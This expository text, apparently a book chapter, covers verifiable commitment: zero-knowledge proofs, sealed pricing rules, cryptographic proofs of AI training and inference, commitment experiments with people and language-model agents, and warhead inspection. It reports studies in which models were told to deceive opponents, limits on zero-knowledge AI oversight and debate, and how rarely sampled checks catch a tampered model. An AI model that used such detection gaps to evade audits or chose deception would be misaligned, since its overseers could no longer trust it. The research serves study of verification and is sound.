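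The verifier learns nothing because it could have written the whole conversation itself. It could start with tails and the answer 50, then work back to 25 as the opening message that fits, and the result would look just like a real round. For the same reason, a recording of the rounds proves nothing to anyone else, which is a drawback if the verifier has to convince its allies. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir avoided this problem by replacing the coin tosses with digits computed from the prover's own messages by a public scrambling procedure. The prover can then publish a single proof that anyone can check.

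The prover must not use the same random number twice. If it answers both questions about 5, the verifier can divide 50 by 5 and get the secret. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) point out in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* that an opponent could force this mistake on a smart card by cutting its power and restarting it. They constructed proofs that protect the secret even then, which could matter if the prover's equipment has to sit in a rival's territory.

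Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, if sealed commitments exist, there is a zero-knowledge proof for any claim that a computer could check quickly when given the right evidence. Their method can prove that the prover has coloured the points of a network in three colours so that linked points always differ. The prover shuffles the colours and seals the colour of every point. The verifier picks a link, the prover opens the seals on the two points it joins, and they repeat this with a new shuffle each time. The method covers every claim of this kind because a computer can translate each one into a colouring problem.

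### Goethe's auction without the lawyer

A promise is often a rule for what a party will do in each case, and the party may not want to publish the rule. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) shows that a party can bind itself to a rule, prove that the rule has certain properties, and run it, without ever disclosing it.

Johann Wolfgang von Goethe once wanted to find out how much the right to publish one of his poems was worth to his publisher. He gave his lawyer a secret price and asked the publisher for a bid. If the bid was at least as high as the secret price, the publisher would get the poem and pay the secret price, not the bid. Otherwise there would be no sale. Since the bid did not affect what he would pay, the publisher had no reason to bid less than the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly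 that.

Goethe needed the lawyer to make the offer credible. If he had kept the price to himself, he could have waited for the bid and then claimed that his price was the same. If he had announced the price, the publisher would have had no reason to reveal what the poem was worth to him. Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a three-step protocol.

1. **Commit.** The designer of the rule seals it and sends the seal to the other party, with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has the stated properties. For example, the proof might establish that nobody can gain by lying.
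2. **Report.** The other party checks the proof, decides whether to take part, and reports whatever the rule needs to know, such as a bid.
3. **Run.** The designer announces the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule gives this outcome for this report.

The hiding requirement concerns someone who sees the messages and tries to guess which of two rules the designer is using, when both have the stated properties. Take any test that such a person could feasibly run. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the test points to rule 1 when the designer is using rule 1, and *p*₂ the chance that it does so when the designer is using rule 2. The protocol is hiding if

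|*p*₁ − *p*₂| ≤ ε,

where ε is a very small number that the parties choose. This must hold after the commit step for any two such rules. After the run step, it must hold for any two that give the same outcome for the report.

The committing requirement constrains the designer. Whatever feasible strategy the designer follows, there must be some rule with the stated properties, fixed before anyone reports, such that

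Pr(all checks pass, but the outcome is not what that rule gives) ≤ ε.

If the checks pass, then except with probability ε, the designer has acted as if it had chosen a rule in advance, whether or not it wrote one down.

Canetti and colleagues prove that a protocol can meet both requirements for any rule, under standard assumptions about which problems are too hard for computers. The honest parties' work increases only slowly as ε shrinks or as a possible cheat's computing power grows. A smartwatch could do the calculations for simple pricing rules.

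A designer that announces the wrong outcome is therefore caught with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is one in a million, then by the deterrence formula a penalty of about a millionth of the gain from cheating is enough. Somebody still has to impose that penalty. The protocol exposes a designer that announces the wrong outcome or refuses to announce one, but it can't make the designer hand over the poem.

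### A hidden price, worked through

In Canetti and colleagues' simplest example, a seller seals a price and a buyer reports what the item is worth to him. Suppose the price can be any whole number from 0 to 7 and the seller chooses 6. She writes it in binary as 110 (one four, one two and no ones) and seals each digit separately.

For illustration, suppose the seller uses 2 and 3 as public base numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. She seals a 0 by raising 2 to a random secret power between 1 and 10, and a 1 by raising 3 to such a power.

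| Digit of the price | Secret power | Calculation | Message to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |
| 1 | 7 | 3⁷ = 2,187 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 2⁵ = 32 | 9 |

The buyer sees 12, 2 and 9. Each could have come from either base. For example, 2¹⁰ also leaves a remainder of 12. Because the powers are random, he can learn nothing about the digits from the messages, however powerful his computer is.

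To open a digit, the seller reveals the power that produced the message. With numbers this small, she could cheat by opening the first digit as 0 with the power 10. With numbers hundreds of digits long, she would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means finding the power of a given base that produces a given result. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this on an ordinary computer. The base numbers have to come from a random source, because a seller who had made one as a power of the other would already know that power and could use it to cheat.

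If the buyer reports 6 or more, the seller opens all three digits, and he buys the item for 6. If he reports 4, she has to prove that her price is at least 5 without revealing it. In binary, 5 is 101. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two digits is 1. So the seller proves that she knows a power of 3 that gives the first message and a power of 3 that gives at least one of the other two. A procedure much like the square-root example lets her do this without showing which one. The buyer learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7.

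A fixed price never gives the buyer a reason to lie, so the seller didn't have to prove that honesty was his best choice, but some other pricing rules do require such a proof. Suppose a seller sets one price for a half chance of getting the item and another for the remaining half chance. The buyer gets the first half chance if half his reported value covers the first price. If it also covers the second price, he gets the item for certain and pays both. With a first price of 4 and a second price of 2, a buyer who values the item at 7 gets nothing if he is honest, because 3.5 is less than 4. If he claims a value of 8, he gets the item for 6 and gains 1. Canetti and colleagues show that honesty is always best exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that her sealed prices meet this condition before the buyer reports anything.

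The same tools could replace the cards and envelopes in the two-period inspection game. The inspector seals a random number from 0 to 127, and the inspectee replies with a random number of its own. The inspector combines the two numbers digit by digit in binary, writing 0 where the digits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is random if either side picked at random. The inspector visits in the first period if the result is below 43, which has a probability just above one third. Only the inspector knows the result until it opens the seal at the end of the year. Canetti and colleagues use a joint draw like this for rules that involve chance.

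Sealed rules could also help with conditional disclosure. State A could seal its program and prove only that the program offers state B a fair share and never attacks B's weak point. B could then admit the inspectors without reading the rest of the program, if it knew that the sealed program controlled A's army.

### Where the digital record ends

A proof about sealed data doesn't show that the data are true. A government that owned 600 missiles could seal the number 400 and prove that the sealed number was below a limit of 500. The proof also wouldn't rule out an undeclared stock.

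Proofs about AI models have the same gap. A developer can prove that it trained a model correctly on a sealed dataset, but *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) has to assume that something outside the proof stops the developer from making up or altering the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes how to prove that a model was trained on a particular authenticated dataset without revealing its contents. Someone still has to authenticate the dataset, and the developer could train another model on different data without disclosing it.

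Other claims depend on an experiment or somebody's judgment. Suppose a company says its secret molecule passes every laboratory test, and a prospective partner, which can order the same tests, wants to verify this. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that no general zero-knowledge method exists for claims of this kind, even if the partner can spend much longer checking than the tests take.

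In the argument, a cheating company picks a molecule at random and behaves just as an honest company would if that molecule had passed its test. The partner can expose the cheat only by testing the molecule, and it can't order the test without knowing what the molecule is. So any method that catches this cheat must also reveal an honest company's secret. This assumes that test results are random, so that only running a test gives any clue to its result. Real tests may be more predictable, and it may still be possible to prove particular claims without revealing the secret. The conclusion also applies to debate, a proposed form of AI oversight in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

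Private proofs become possible again if the laboratory attaches a digital signature to each result, a code that only the laboratory can produce but anyone can check. The company can then prove that it holds signed passes for every test without revealing the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues acknowledge that the partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results, and that the laboratory sees the molecule. Rival states could use the same method if they both trusted a sensor to sign its readings. For nuclear warhead inspections, physicists have instead tried to design measurements that do not reveal the secret information. Proposals for monitoring data centres rely on trusted records of what the chips do.

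A claim must also be precise enough to prove. Canetti and colleagues note that a company could prove that it follows a law written in formal terms, but not that it respects the law's spirit. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a company likewise proves only specific facts, such as which model produced a decision, and auditors judge whether those facts meet the legal requirement.

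### What the answers give away

Even when a proof reveals only its conclusion, that conclusion may be sensitive. Canetti and colleagues mention a family of rules in which a single outcome, together with the reports, reveals every hidden number in the rule.

Repeated answers about the same secret can also reveal more of it. Suppose a state seals its missile count, a number from 0 to 1,023, and lets a rival ask whether the count is above any threshold the rival chooses. Each answer can halve the range, so ten answers reveal the number. If the rival could only ask whether the number equals a particular guess, it might need 1,023 answers. Yueksel (2026) shows in *Verification with Transfer* that becoming certain of a secret of *k* binary digits by guessing takes 2*ᵏ* − 1 checks when all values are equally likely. A treaty should therefore fix which questions the verifier may ask as well as how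 many. Asking every month whether a stock is below the same limit reveals much less than asking about a new limit each time.

### Hard problems and old messages

Quantum computers may one day solve the discrete logarithm problem, which would break the seal in the price example. Canetti and colleagues' general protocol can rely on other problems instead, including some that cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers.

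In the price example, a quantum computer would let the seller open a digit as either 0 or 1, but it wouldn't help the buyer read old messages, because each message fits both values equally well. In some other schemes, no computer could change the sealed value, but a powerful enough one could read it. No scheme can protect unconditionally against both changing and reading the value. If a message fits two values, a sender with unlimited computing power can find both openings, and if it fits only one, a receiver with unlimited power can find the value.

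Daley's concern that a rival might analyse stored data with better tools is a reason for states to choose seals that hide unconditionally. A seal has to bind only until the parties settle the outcome, but it may have to keep the secret for decades.

### The cost of proving large computations

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a computation usually takes at least a thousand times as much work as doing it, because the prover has to do cryptographic work for every elementary step. A large AI model takes billions of these steps to produce a single word. The table combines figures from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) with a projection from *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026). Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model.

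| What the prover shows | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| It performed one training step correctly (Kaizen) | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| It added the promised privacy noise during training (DPproof) | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| The sealed model produced this output (NanoZK) | 124 million | about 14 minutes |
| The sealed model gets this score on a test (zkLLMPoT) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
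| The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's rate, a training run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove, even for a model about a thousand times smaller than the largest in the table. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by not proving the training. The developer seals the finished model before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't tune the model to it. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took.

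The reported times add up separate benchmarks of the main operations on synthetic data, for a text of 512 word fragments, so a complete proof could take longer. The proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a general guarantee of safety.

Wang proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs through sealed intermediate values. Twelve graphics processors in parallel could then cut the projected time from 14 minutes to about two. The method hides the model from the verifier, but the company running the model still sees the user's question. Such proofs remain impractical for the most advanced models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and estimated that the extra cost was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

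Anchuri and colleagues reduce proving times from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The company that runs the model seals every intermediate value. The customer picks a random path through the model from the output back to the input, and the company opens the values along the path and everything that feeds directly into them. The customer recomputes each step on the path. In experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues substituted a similar model for the promised one, and every path they tried showed a measurable difference.

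A more careful cheat could tamper with a single value in a layer of *N* values. Checking one random path would then catch it with probability at most 1/*N*. For a layer of 4,096 values, the deterrence formula requires a penalty at least 4,095 times the gain from cheating. Even if the cheat did this every time, the chance of catching it within about 2,800 checks would be at most about 50%. Anchuri and colleagues think the method suits companies that answer many queries and face heavy penalties.

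The method is fast partly because it reveals the opened values and some of the model's parameters to the customer. More checks raise the chance of catching a cheat, but they also expose more of an honest company's model. That exposure may be acceptable between a company and its customers, but probably not between states that treat their models as military secrets.

### Promises that a party can prove in private

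*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a given output, proofs that a developer carried out each training step, and proofs that the training had some particular property. The property can also be chosen later. In ZkAudit, a system that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the developer seals its data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data and model. Another system proves that a developer followed fairness rules when training a decision tree, a simple kind of model, without revealing the tree or the data.

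The table lists promises that these tools can support, with what the verifier would have to learn in some other way.

| Promise | What the party can prove in private | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To follow a rule chosen in advance | The sealed rule gives the announced outcome | Whether the party carries out the outcome |
| To keep a stock below a limit | The sealed number is below the limit | Whether the number is true, and whether there is another stock |
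| To use only an approved model | The sealed model produced this answer | Which model produced any answers without proofs |
| To release only models that pass a test | The sealed model's score on a test chosen afterwards | Whether the test measures what matters, and whether this is the model in use |
| To train only on approved data | This model comes from the authenticated data | Whether the party has trained other models |

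The parties can sometimes close the gap in the third row by changing the promise. If a company promises to attach a proof to every answer, a customer who receives an answer without one has found a violation and doesn't need to search the company's computers. This works only for answers that reach someone willing to report a missing proof, so it can't reveal a model that the company uses only for itself.

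## Experiments with people and with AI agents

The same game often has several equilibria. In Bagwell's noisy-leader game, commitment has no value in one equilibrium and nearly its full value in another. Programs that read each other's code can end up cooperating or defecting. Experiments can show which outcome people and AI systems reach, though usually the stakes are small and an experimenter guarantees that everyone follows the rules.

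### When followers see the leader's move imperfectly

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 142 people at Humboldt University in Berlin. The table shows the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first. The payoffs rank in the same order as in Bagwell's example, but no outcome pays both players equally, so a preference for equal shares could not decide the result.

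| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader wrote a move on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the wrong one on the outside of the envelope. One of the 100 chips led to the wrong move in one version, and ten did in another. The follower read the outside, chose a reply and then opened the envelope to see the true move. Players kept their roles throughout and never met the same opponent twice.

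| Error rate of the report | Leaders | Played S in the first round | Played S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five rounds) | 20 | 75% | 70% |
| 1% (five rounds) | 20 | 65% | 95% |
| 10% (five rounds) | 20 | 35% | 70% |
| 10% (ten rounds) | 11 | 27% | 82% |

Most leaders in the bottom three rows ended up playing S, so they kept the value of commitment. If the players had learned the pure-strategy equilibrium, all of these leaders would have ended up playing C.

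This was possible because the followers believed the reports. When the report in the envelope was S, they replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases. Against followers who believe every report, a leader facing 10% noise earns an average of 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C. Leaders learned this over a few rounds and changed their play.

In the last round of the longest session, two of the eleven leaders still played C, and they explained afterwards that it seemed less risky. With that many leaders playing C, a report of C is right two times in three, so followers were right to act on it. In theory, this uncertainty about what leaders will play restores the value of commitment. The result also fits Morgan and Várdy's finding that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational.

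Huck and Müller thought that leaders in the version without noise got bored and tried C for a change, while the envelopes kept the other groups interested, so the table doesn't establish that a little noise helps. The experiment also produced too few reports of C to show whether followers randomize as the mixed equilibrium requires. Huck and Müller expected play to settle somewhere between the two predictions if players had more than two moves to choose from. Because the reports were free, the experiment can't show whether followers who trusted their leaders would have paid to check on them.

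### Binding oneself to a reporting policy

A party can also commit to a policy about what it will disclose. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2021), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego studied such policies with 384 students at New York University. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. A receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly. A sender, who knew the colour, earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

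Before the draw, the sender announced a plan for how often it would send the messages "red", "blue" or nothing for each colour of ball. After seeing the ball, it could secretly choose a different plan. The announced plan determined the message 20%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the treatment. The sender could lie in half the treatments, while in the rest it could only tell the truth or stay silent, as if its messages were unforgeable evidence.

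Suppose the sender must always follow its announced policy. If it always reports the color truthfully, the receiver guesses red one time in three. The sender does better by announcing that it will say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A message of "red" is then right half the time, which is just enough to make guessing red worthwhile, so the receiver guesses red two times in three. A sender that can't lie can achieve the same result by staying silent whenever the first sender would say "red" and revealing the other blue balls. So in theory, a ban on lying makes no difference when the policy is fully binding.

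The ban on lying matters a great deal when the policy seldom applies. Receivers have no reason to believe senders who can lie. Under the ban, silence looks suspicious, so senders do best to reveal everything.

The next table shows how much information the senders gave, from 0 (none) to 1 (the receiver could always tell the colour). The measure assumes the receiver draws the right conclusions, so it leaves out the real receivers' mistakes.

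| How often the announced policy applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senders can't lie**: predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| **Senders can't lie**: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| **Senders can lie**: predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Senders can lie**: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The values in both observed rows change in the predicted direction. Senders also broke their word when they could do so in secret. In the treatment where they could lie and the policy applied 80% of the time, the announced policies alone would have scored 0.43, and the secret plans 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this, because they gave much less attention to an announced policy that seldom applied.

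The two observed figures in the last column should have been equal, but they differ. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness": some senders behaved as if their announcements didn't bind them. Such senders reveal everything when they can't lie and say nothing useful when they can. An aversion to lying would not explain the gap, because it would have raised the values in the bottom row.

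Even when policies were fully binding, senders who couldn't lie gave more than twice as much information as those who could. This is a reason for designers of verification systems to prefer evidence that is hard to forge. The experiment is weaker evidence about promises of restraint, because the senders were promising to report, the software enforced their promises, and the figures come from the last ten of 25 rounds, after everyone had practised.

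### Language models that read each other's programs

An AI system that relies on another system's program has to understand that program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve language models the code of 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when comments and telltale program names had been removed, and 84% when every name in the code was a meaningless string. Programs that randomize were harder to predict.

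An error rate of 12% to 16% might be low enough to deter cheating if errors were equally likely for every program. But a cheater would look for a program the reader is likely to misjudge, and these programs came from a public library whose contributors had no reason to disguise them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. The models then saw the results and the opposing code and wrote new programs, for ten generations. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game in which a player who takes the other's coin gains one point and the other loses two. The researchers told some models only to maximize their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing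 ten times.

The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest models lost only moderately to the others. But in a simulated population where successful types spread, the population could stabilize as all honest or all deceptive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the purely self-interested models took over in the coin game.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first generation and much less after that. By then the agents writing the programs had seen how their opponents behaved, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they shifted toward simple programs that respond to the other side's past moves. This makes it hard to say what readable code contributed, because players who meet repeatedly can cooperate through reciprocity alone. The study also used only one model to write the programs.

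### Promises in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a game without repeated rounds or code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. Each player has published a short policy in plain English, which can make the dictator's choice depend on the recipient's policy. A language model reads both policies and carries out the dictator's. The paper reproduces all nine policies it tests and pairs each one with every other and with a copy of itself.

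A player that receives *v* units gets a payoff of ln(1 + *v*), so extra units are worth less to a player that already has many. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68, and raises the recipient's by ln 31, or about 3.43. A policy therefore gains overall from sharing with five players if this leads one more player to share with it.

| Policy | Shares with | Receives a share from | Total payoff |
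|---|---|---|---|
| Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 59.1 |
| Always share | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 48.1 |
| Always take | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 40.4 |

The policy in the top row ranked first overall, and the policy in the bottom row ranked last. But if an equal share were worth less than half as much as the whole, taking would rank first.

When two copies of the top policy meet, its text is consistent with both copies sharing or both taking. FairBot resolves the same circularity with a proof. Here the judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing because it interpreted the policy as cooperative in spirit. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. This agreement is encouraging, but rivals who rely on plain-language promises would have to agree on who interprets them.

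Well-meant promises can also conflict. One policy takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters, and another takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional giver. Each therefore takes from the other, though both share with ordinary cooperators.

The judge carries out every policy exactly as written, so no player can publish one policy and follow another. The tournament shows which promises do well when everyone can rely on them, but not how a player could prove that it follows its published policy.

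### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games, with instructions to maximize their own points. Without support, nearly all of them defected, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

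In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The researchers tried four kinds of support.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see the new partner's record. In a fuller version they also see the records of that partner's past partners.
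- **A mediator.** Players may let a mediator with a published rule choose for them. For example, it could cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player that delegates alone.
- **A contract.** Players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector has to pay its victim 2, it ends up with 1 and the victim with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

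The models proposed and voted on the mediators' rules and the contracts. In the next table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Support | Equal mix of models | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | – |
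| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four kinds of support, so the differences come from how the models used them. Reputation is the hardest to use, because a player has to work out what a stranger's record implies and how later strangers will judge its own response. The models did this badly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, and longer histories made the results worse. With a contract, players have little to work out once they have accepted it, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

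Although the models made more than 50,000 decisions, each combination of players played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. More importantly, the software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rule without fail, so the 80% in the bottom row is what contracts achieve when checking and enforcement are perfect and free. For rivals with no court to enforce their agreements, the 59% for repetition is more impressive, because repetition needs no outside enforcer.

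### Negotiations that the chip forgets

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that an inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description can use it without paying. In 2025, Stephenson and colleagues proposed a solution they call an NDAI agreement (from NDA, for non-disclosure agreement, and AI). *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) describes how it works.

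1. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a chip described earlier.
2. The inventor's agent explains the invention, and the two agents negotiate a price.
3. If they agree, the chip releases the invention and a binding commitment to pay at the same time.
4. If they don't, the chip deletes the whole negotiation, and the investor learns only that there was no deal.

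An NDAI agreement is a form of DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure in which the guarantee against exploitation comes from deleting the disclosed information. People can't offer this guarantee themselves because they can't forget on command.

The guarantee depends on the chip being secure. Stephenson and colleagues propose spreading the secret across hardware from several independent providers, so that breaking into one provider's hardware reveals nothing. Even so, they find that this fully protects only secrets below a certain value, and that the inventor should reveal only part of an invention worth more than that. The secrets that powerful rivals most want to protect may well be above that limit.

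Before their main experiment, Bottazzi and Park tested confidential negotiations between AI players in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances. They expected players with access to confidential negotiations to form more alliances, but those players formed fewer and weaker ones. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models couldn't tell when they were protected.

To find out, they gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent and had a buyer's agent ask for the technical details. They used ten inventions and four descriptions of the agent's surroundings. They ran each combination of model, invention and description five times, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

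| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They are not secure | 0.30 |
| They are secure (no evidence) | 0.45 |
| They are secure, and a check confirms it | 0.47 |
| They are secure, but a check fails | 0.09 |

A claim of security alone raised disclosure by about half. A successful check added almost nothing on average, but the effect varied widely between models. After a successful check, disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.75 to 0.22 for GPT-4o. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, though GPT-5.2's disclosure was still 0.44.

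Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it measured whether models accept a report of safety. None of the models ran in a secure environment, and the researchers wrote the result of each check. A model receives only text and computes the same answer on any machine, so it can't distinguish a genuine certificate from a forged one without some outside way of checking. Accepting a report too readily would be dangerous if the buyer could forge it. The instruction to run a check before replying may also have made some models suspicious, whatever the result.

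The inventor could check the chip's certificate on its own computer before sending the secret, instead of relying on the agent's judgment. But this check would not help an agent decide how freely to talk once it was inside, which seems to have been the difficulty in Diplomacy.

### From small games to powerful rivals

People and AI models both acted on evidence that they could have ignored. The followers in Berlin believed imperfect reports, and the models became guarded when a check failed. Both also did better with rules that left them less to work out. Fréchette and colleagues' senders gave more information when they couldn't lie than when they had to recognize how a binding policy could help them, and Tewolde and colleagues' models cooperated more under contracts than under reputations. Theory had treated the alternatives as equally good in both cases. The followers nearly always trusted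 good news, but the models handled it inconsistently.

The deterrence threshold, *g* / (*g* + *L*), stays the same if every payoff is a million times larger, so small stakes are not a problem in themselves. But a government might not survive a single error that misreported S as C, while a leader in Berlin whose envelope did so lost at most 3.20 marks and played again a few minutes later.

The short games are harder to generalize from, because most of the encouraging results came after practice or simulated selection. Rivals negotiating a treaty may get only one attempt, so the first round is the better guide. With 10% noise, only 10 of the 31 leaders played S in the first round, compared with 15 of 20 when followers could see perfectly. Players may therefore be unwilling to rely on an imperfect check, even one that would work, until they have learned how others respond to it. Rivals could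 get some practice by starting with less important agreements.

The experiments also gave players assurances that real rivals would have to obtain for themselves. Huck and Müller told everyone the error rate and let the leaders draw the chips. Nobody could tamper with an envelope, keep a second urn or refuse to pay under a contract. States put much of their verification effort into obtaining such assurances, starting with the assurance that they can trust the measuring instrument.

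## Tests of warhead inspection that hides the design

Nuclear warheads are especially hard to measure with an instrument that both sides trust. Treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could check by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty on dismantled or stored warheads would require inspectors to check the warheads themselves, because otherwise a state could hand over a dummy and keep the real weapon. But an inspector who studied a warhead closely enough to recognize it would also learn about its design. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) reports a widespread view that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing such information. Nuclear states also fear that sharing it would weaken their deterrents.

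The inspector has to become confident that an object is a real warhead while learning nothing else about it. Physicists' work on this problem is probably the most developed attempt to build a physical check that reveals only one fact.

### Red light, green light

The older solution is an information barrier, a closed machine that measures the warhead in detail, analyses the data and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host, which owns the warhead, has to be sure that the machine doesn't leak what it measures, while the inspector has to be sure that the green light reflects a genuine measurement, even though the host will probably have had possession of the machine beforehand.

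Some of these machines test for agreed attributes. Between 1996 and 2002, for example, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that would confirm the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and limits on its composition. But the host knows exactly which fakes will pass such a test. If the test requires at least two kilograms of plutonium, the host can remove everything above two kilograms. Other machines compare the whole measurement with a template, which is a measurement taken from a trusted warhead. These machines are harder to fool, but they must handle much more secret data.

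Either way, both sides have to trust the electronics. A paper by Philippe, Glaser and others in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop of nuclear materials specialists, describes how difficult this is. The host will probably supply the parts, and it could alter a chip in ways that no test available at the time would detect. The inspector could choose one circuit out of ten at random and take the other nine apart. But a hidden circuit might act only at a certain temperature, and the host usually won't let anyone re-examine a machine that has measured a real warhead. The host, in turn, worries that the machine contains a hidden channel that leaks its secrets. Britain and Norway showed that two countries can develop a strong barrier together, but Philippe and the others doubted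 that any such machine would satisfy a truly sceptical host and inspector.

### Marbles and neutrons

An alternative is to avoid recording the secret. Suppose Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles, between 1 and 100, and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, she secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He would have counted 100 whatever the number was, so he learns only that the cups match.

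If the cups hold 30 and 40, Alice can prepare buckets with 70 and 60, but she needs Bob to pair them correctly, which he will do half the time. Otherwise he counts 90 in one bucket and 110 in the other.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, replaced the cups with warheads and the marbles with neutrons. A beam of fast neutrons passes through an object and makes an image on a bank of detectors behind it, much as X-rays make an image of a bone. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can make it boil into a visible bubble, which stays in place and can be counted. The tubes have no electronics for the host to tamper with or the inspector to spy through.

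1. The two sides agree on a reference item that the inspector accepts as a real warhead, and on a bubble count *N* that each detector would reach if nothing stood in the beam.
2. The host, alone, exposes two sets of detectors to neutrons until each detector holds the complement of what it expects the warhead to add. Where the warhead would let 600 neutrons register out of 1,000, for example, the host preloads about 400 bubbles.
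3. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with the reference item and which with the test item. The detectors stay covered so that nobody can read the preloads.
4. The beam passes through each item in its container and adds the warhead's image to the preload.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the items match, every detector holds about *N*, and the image is flat.

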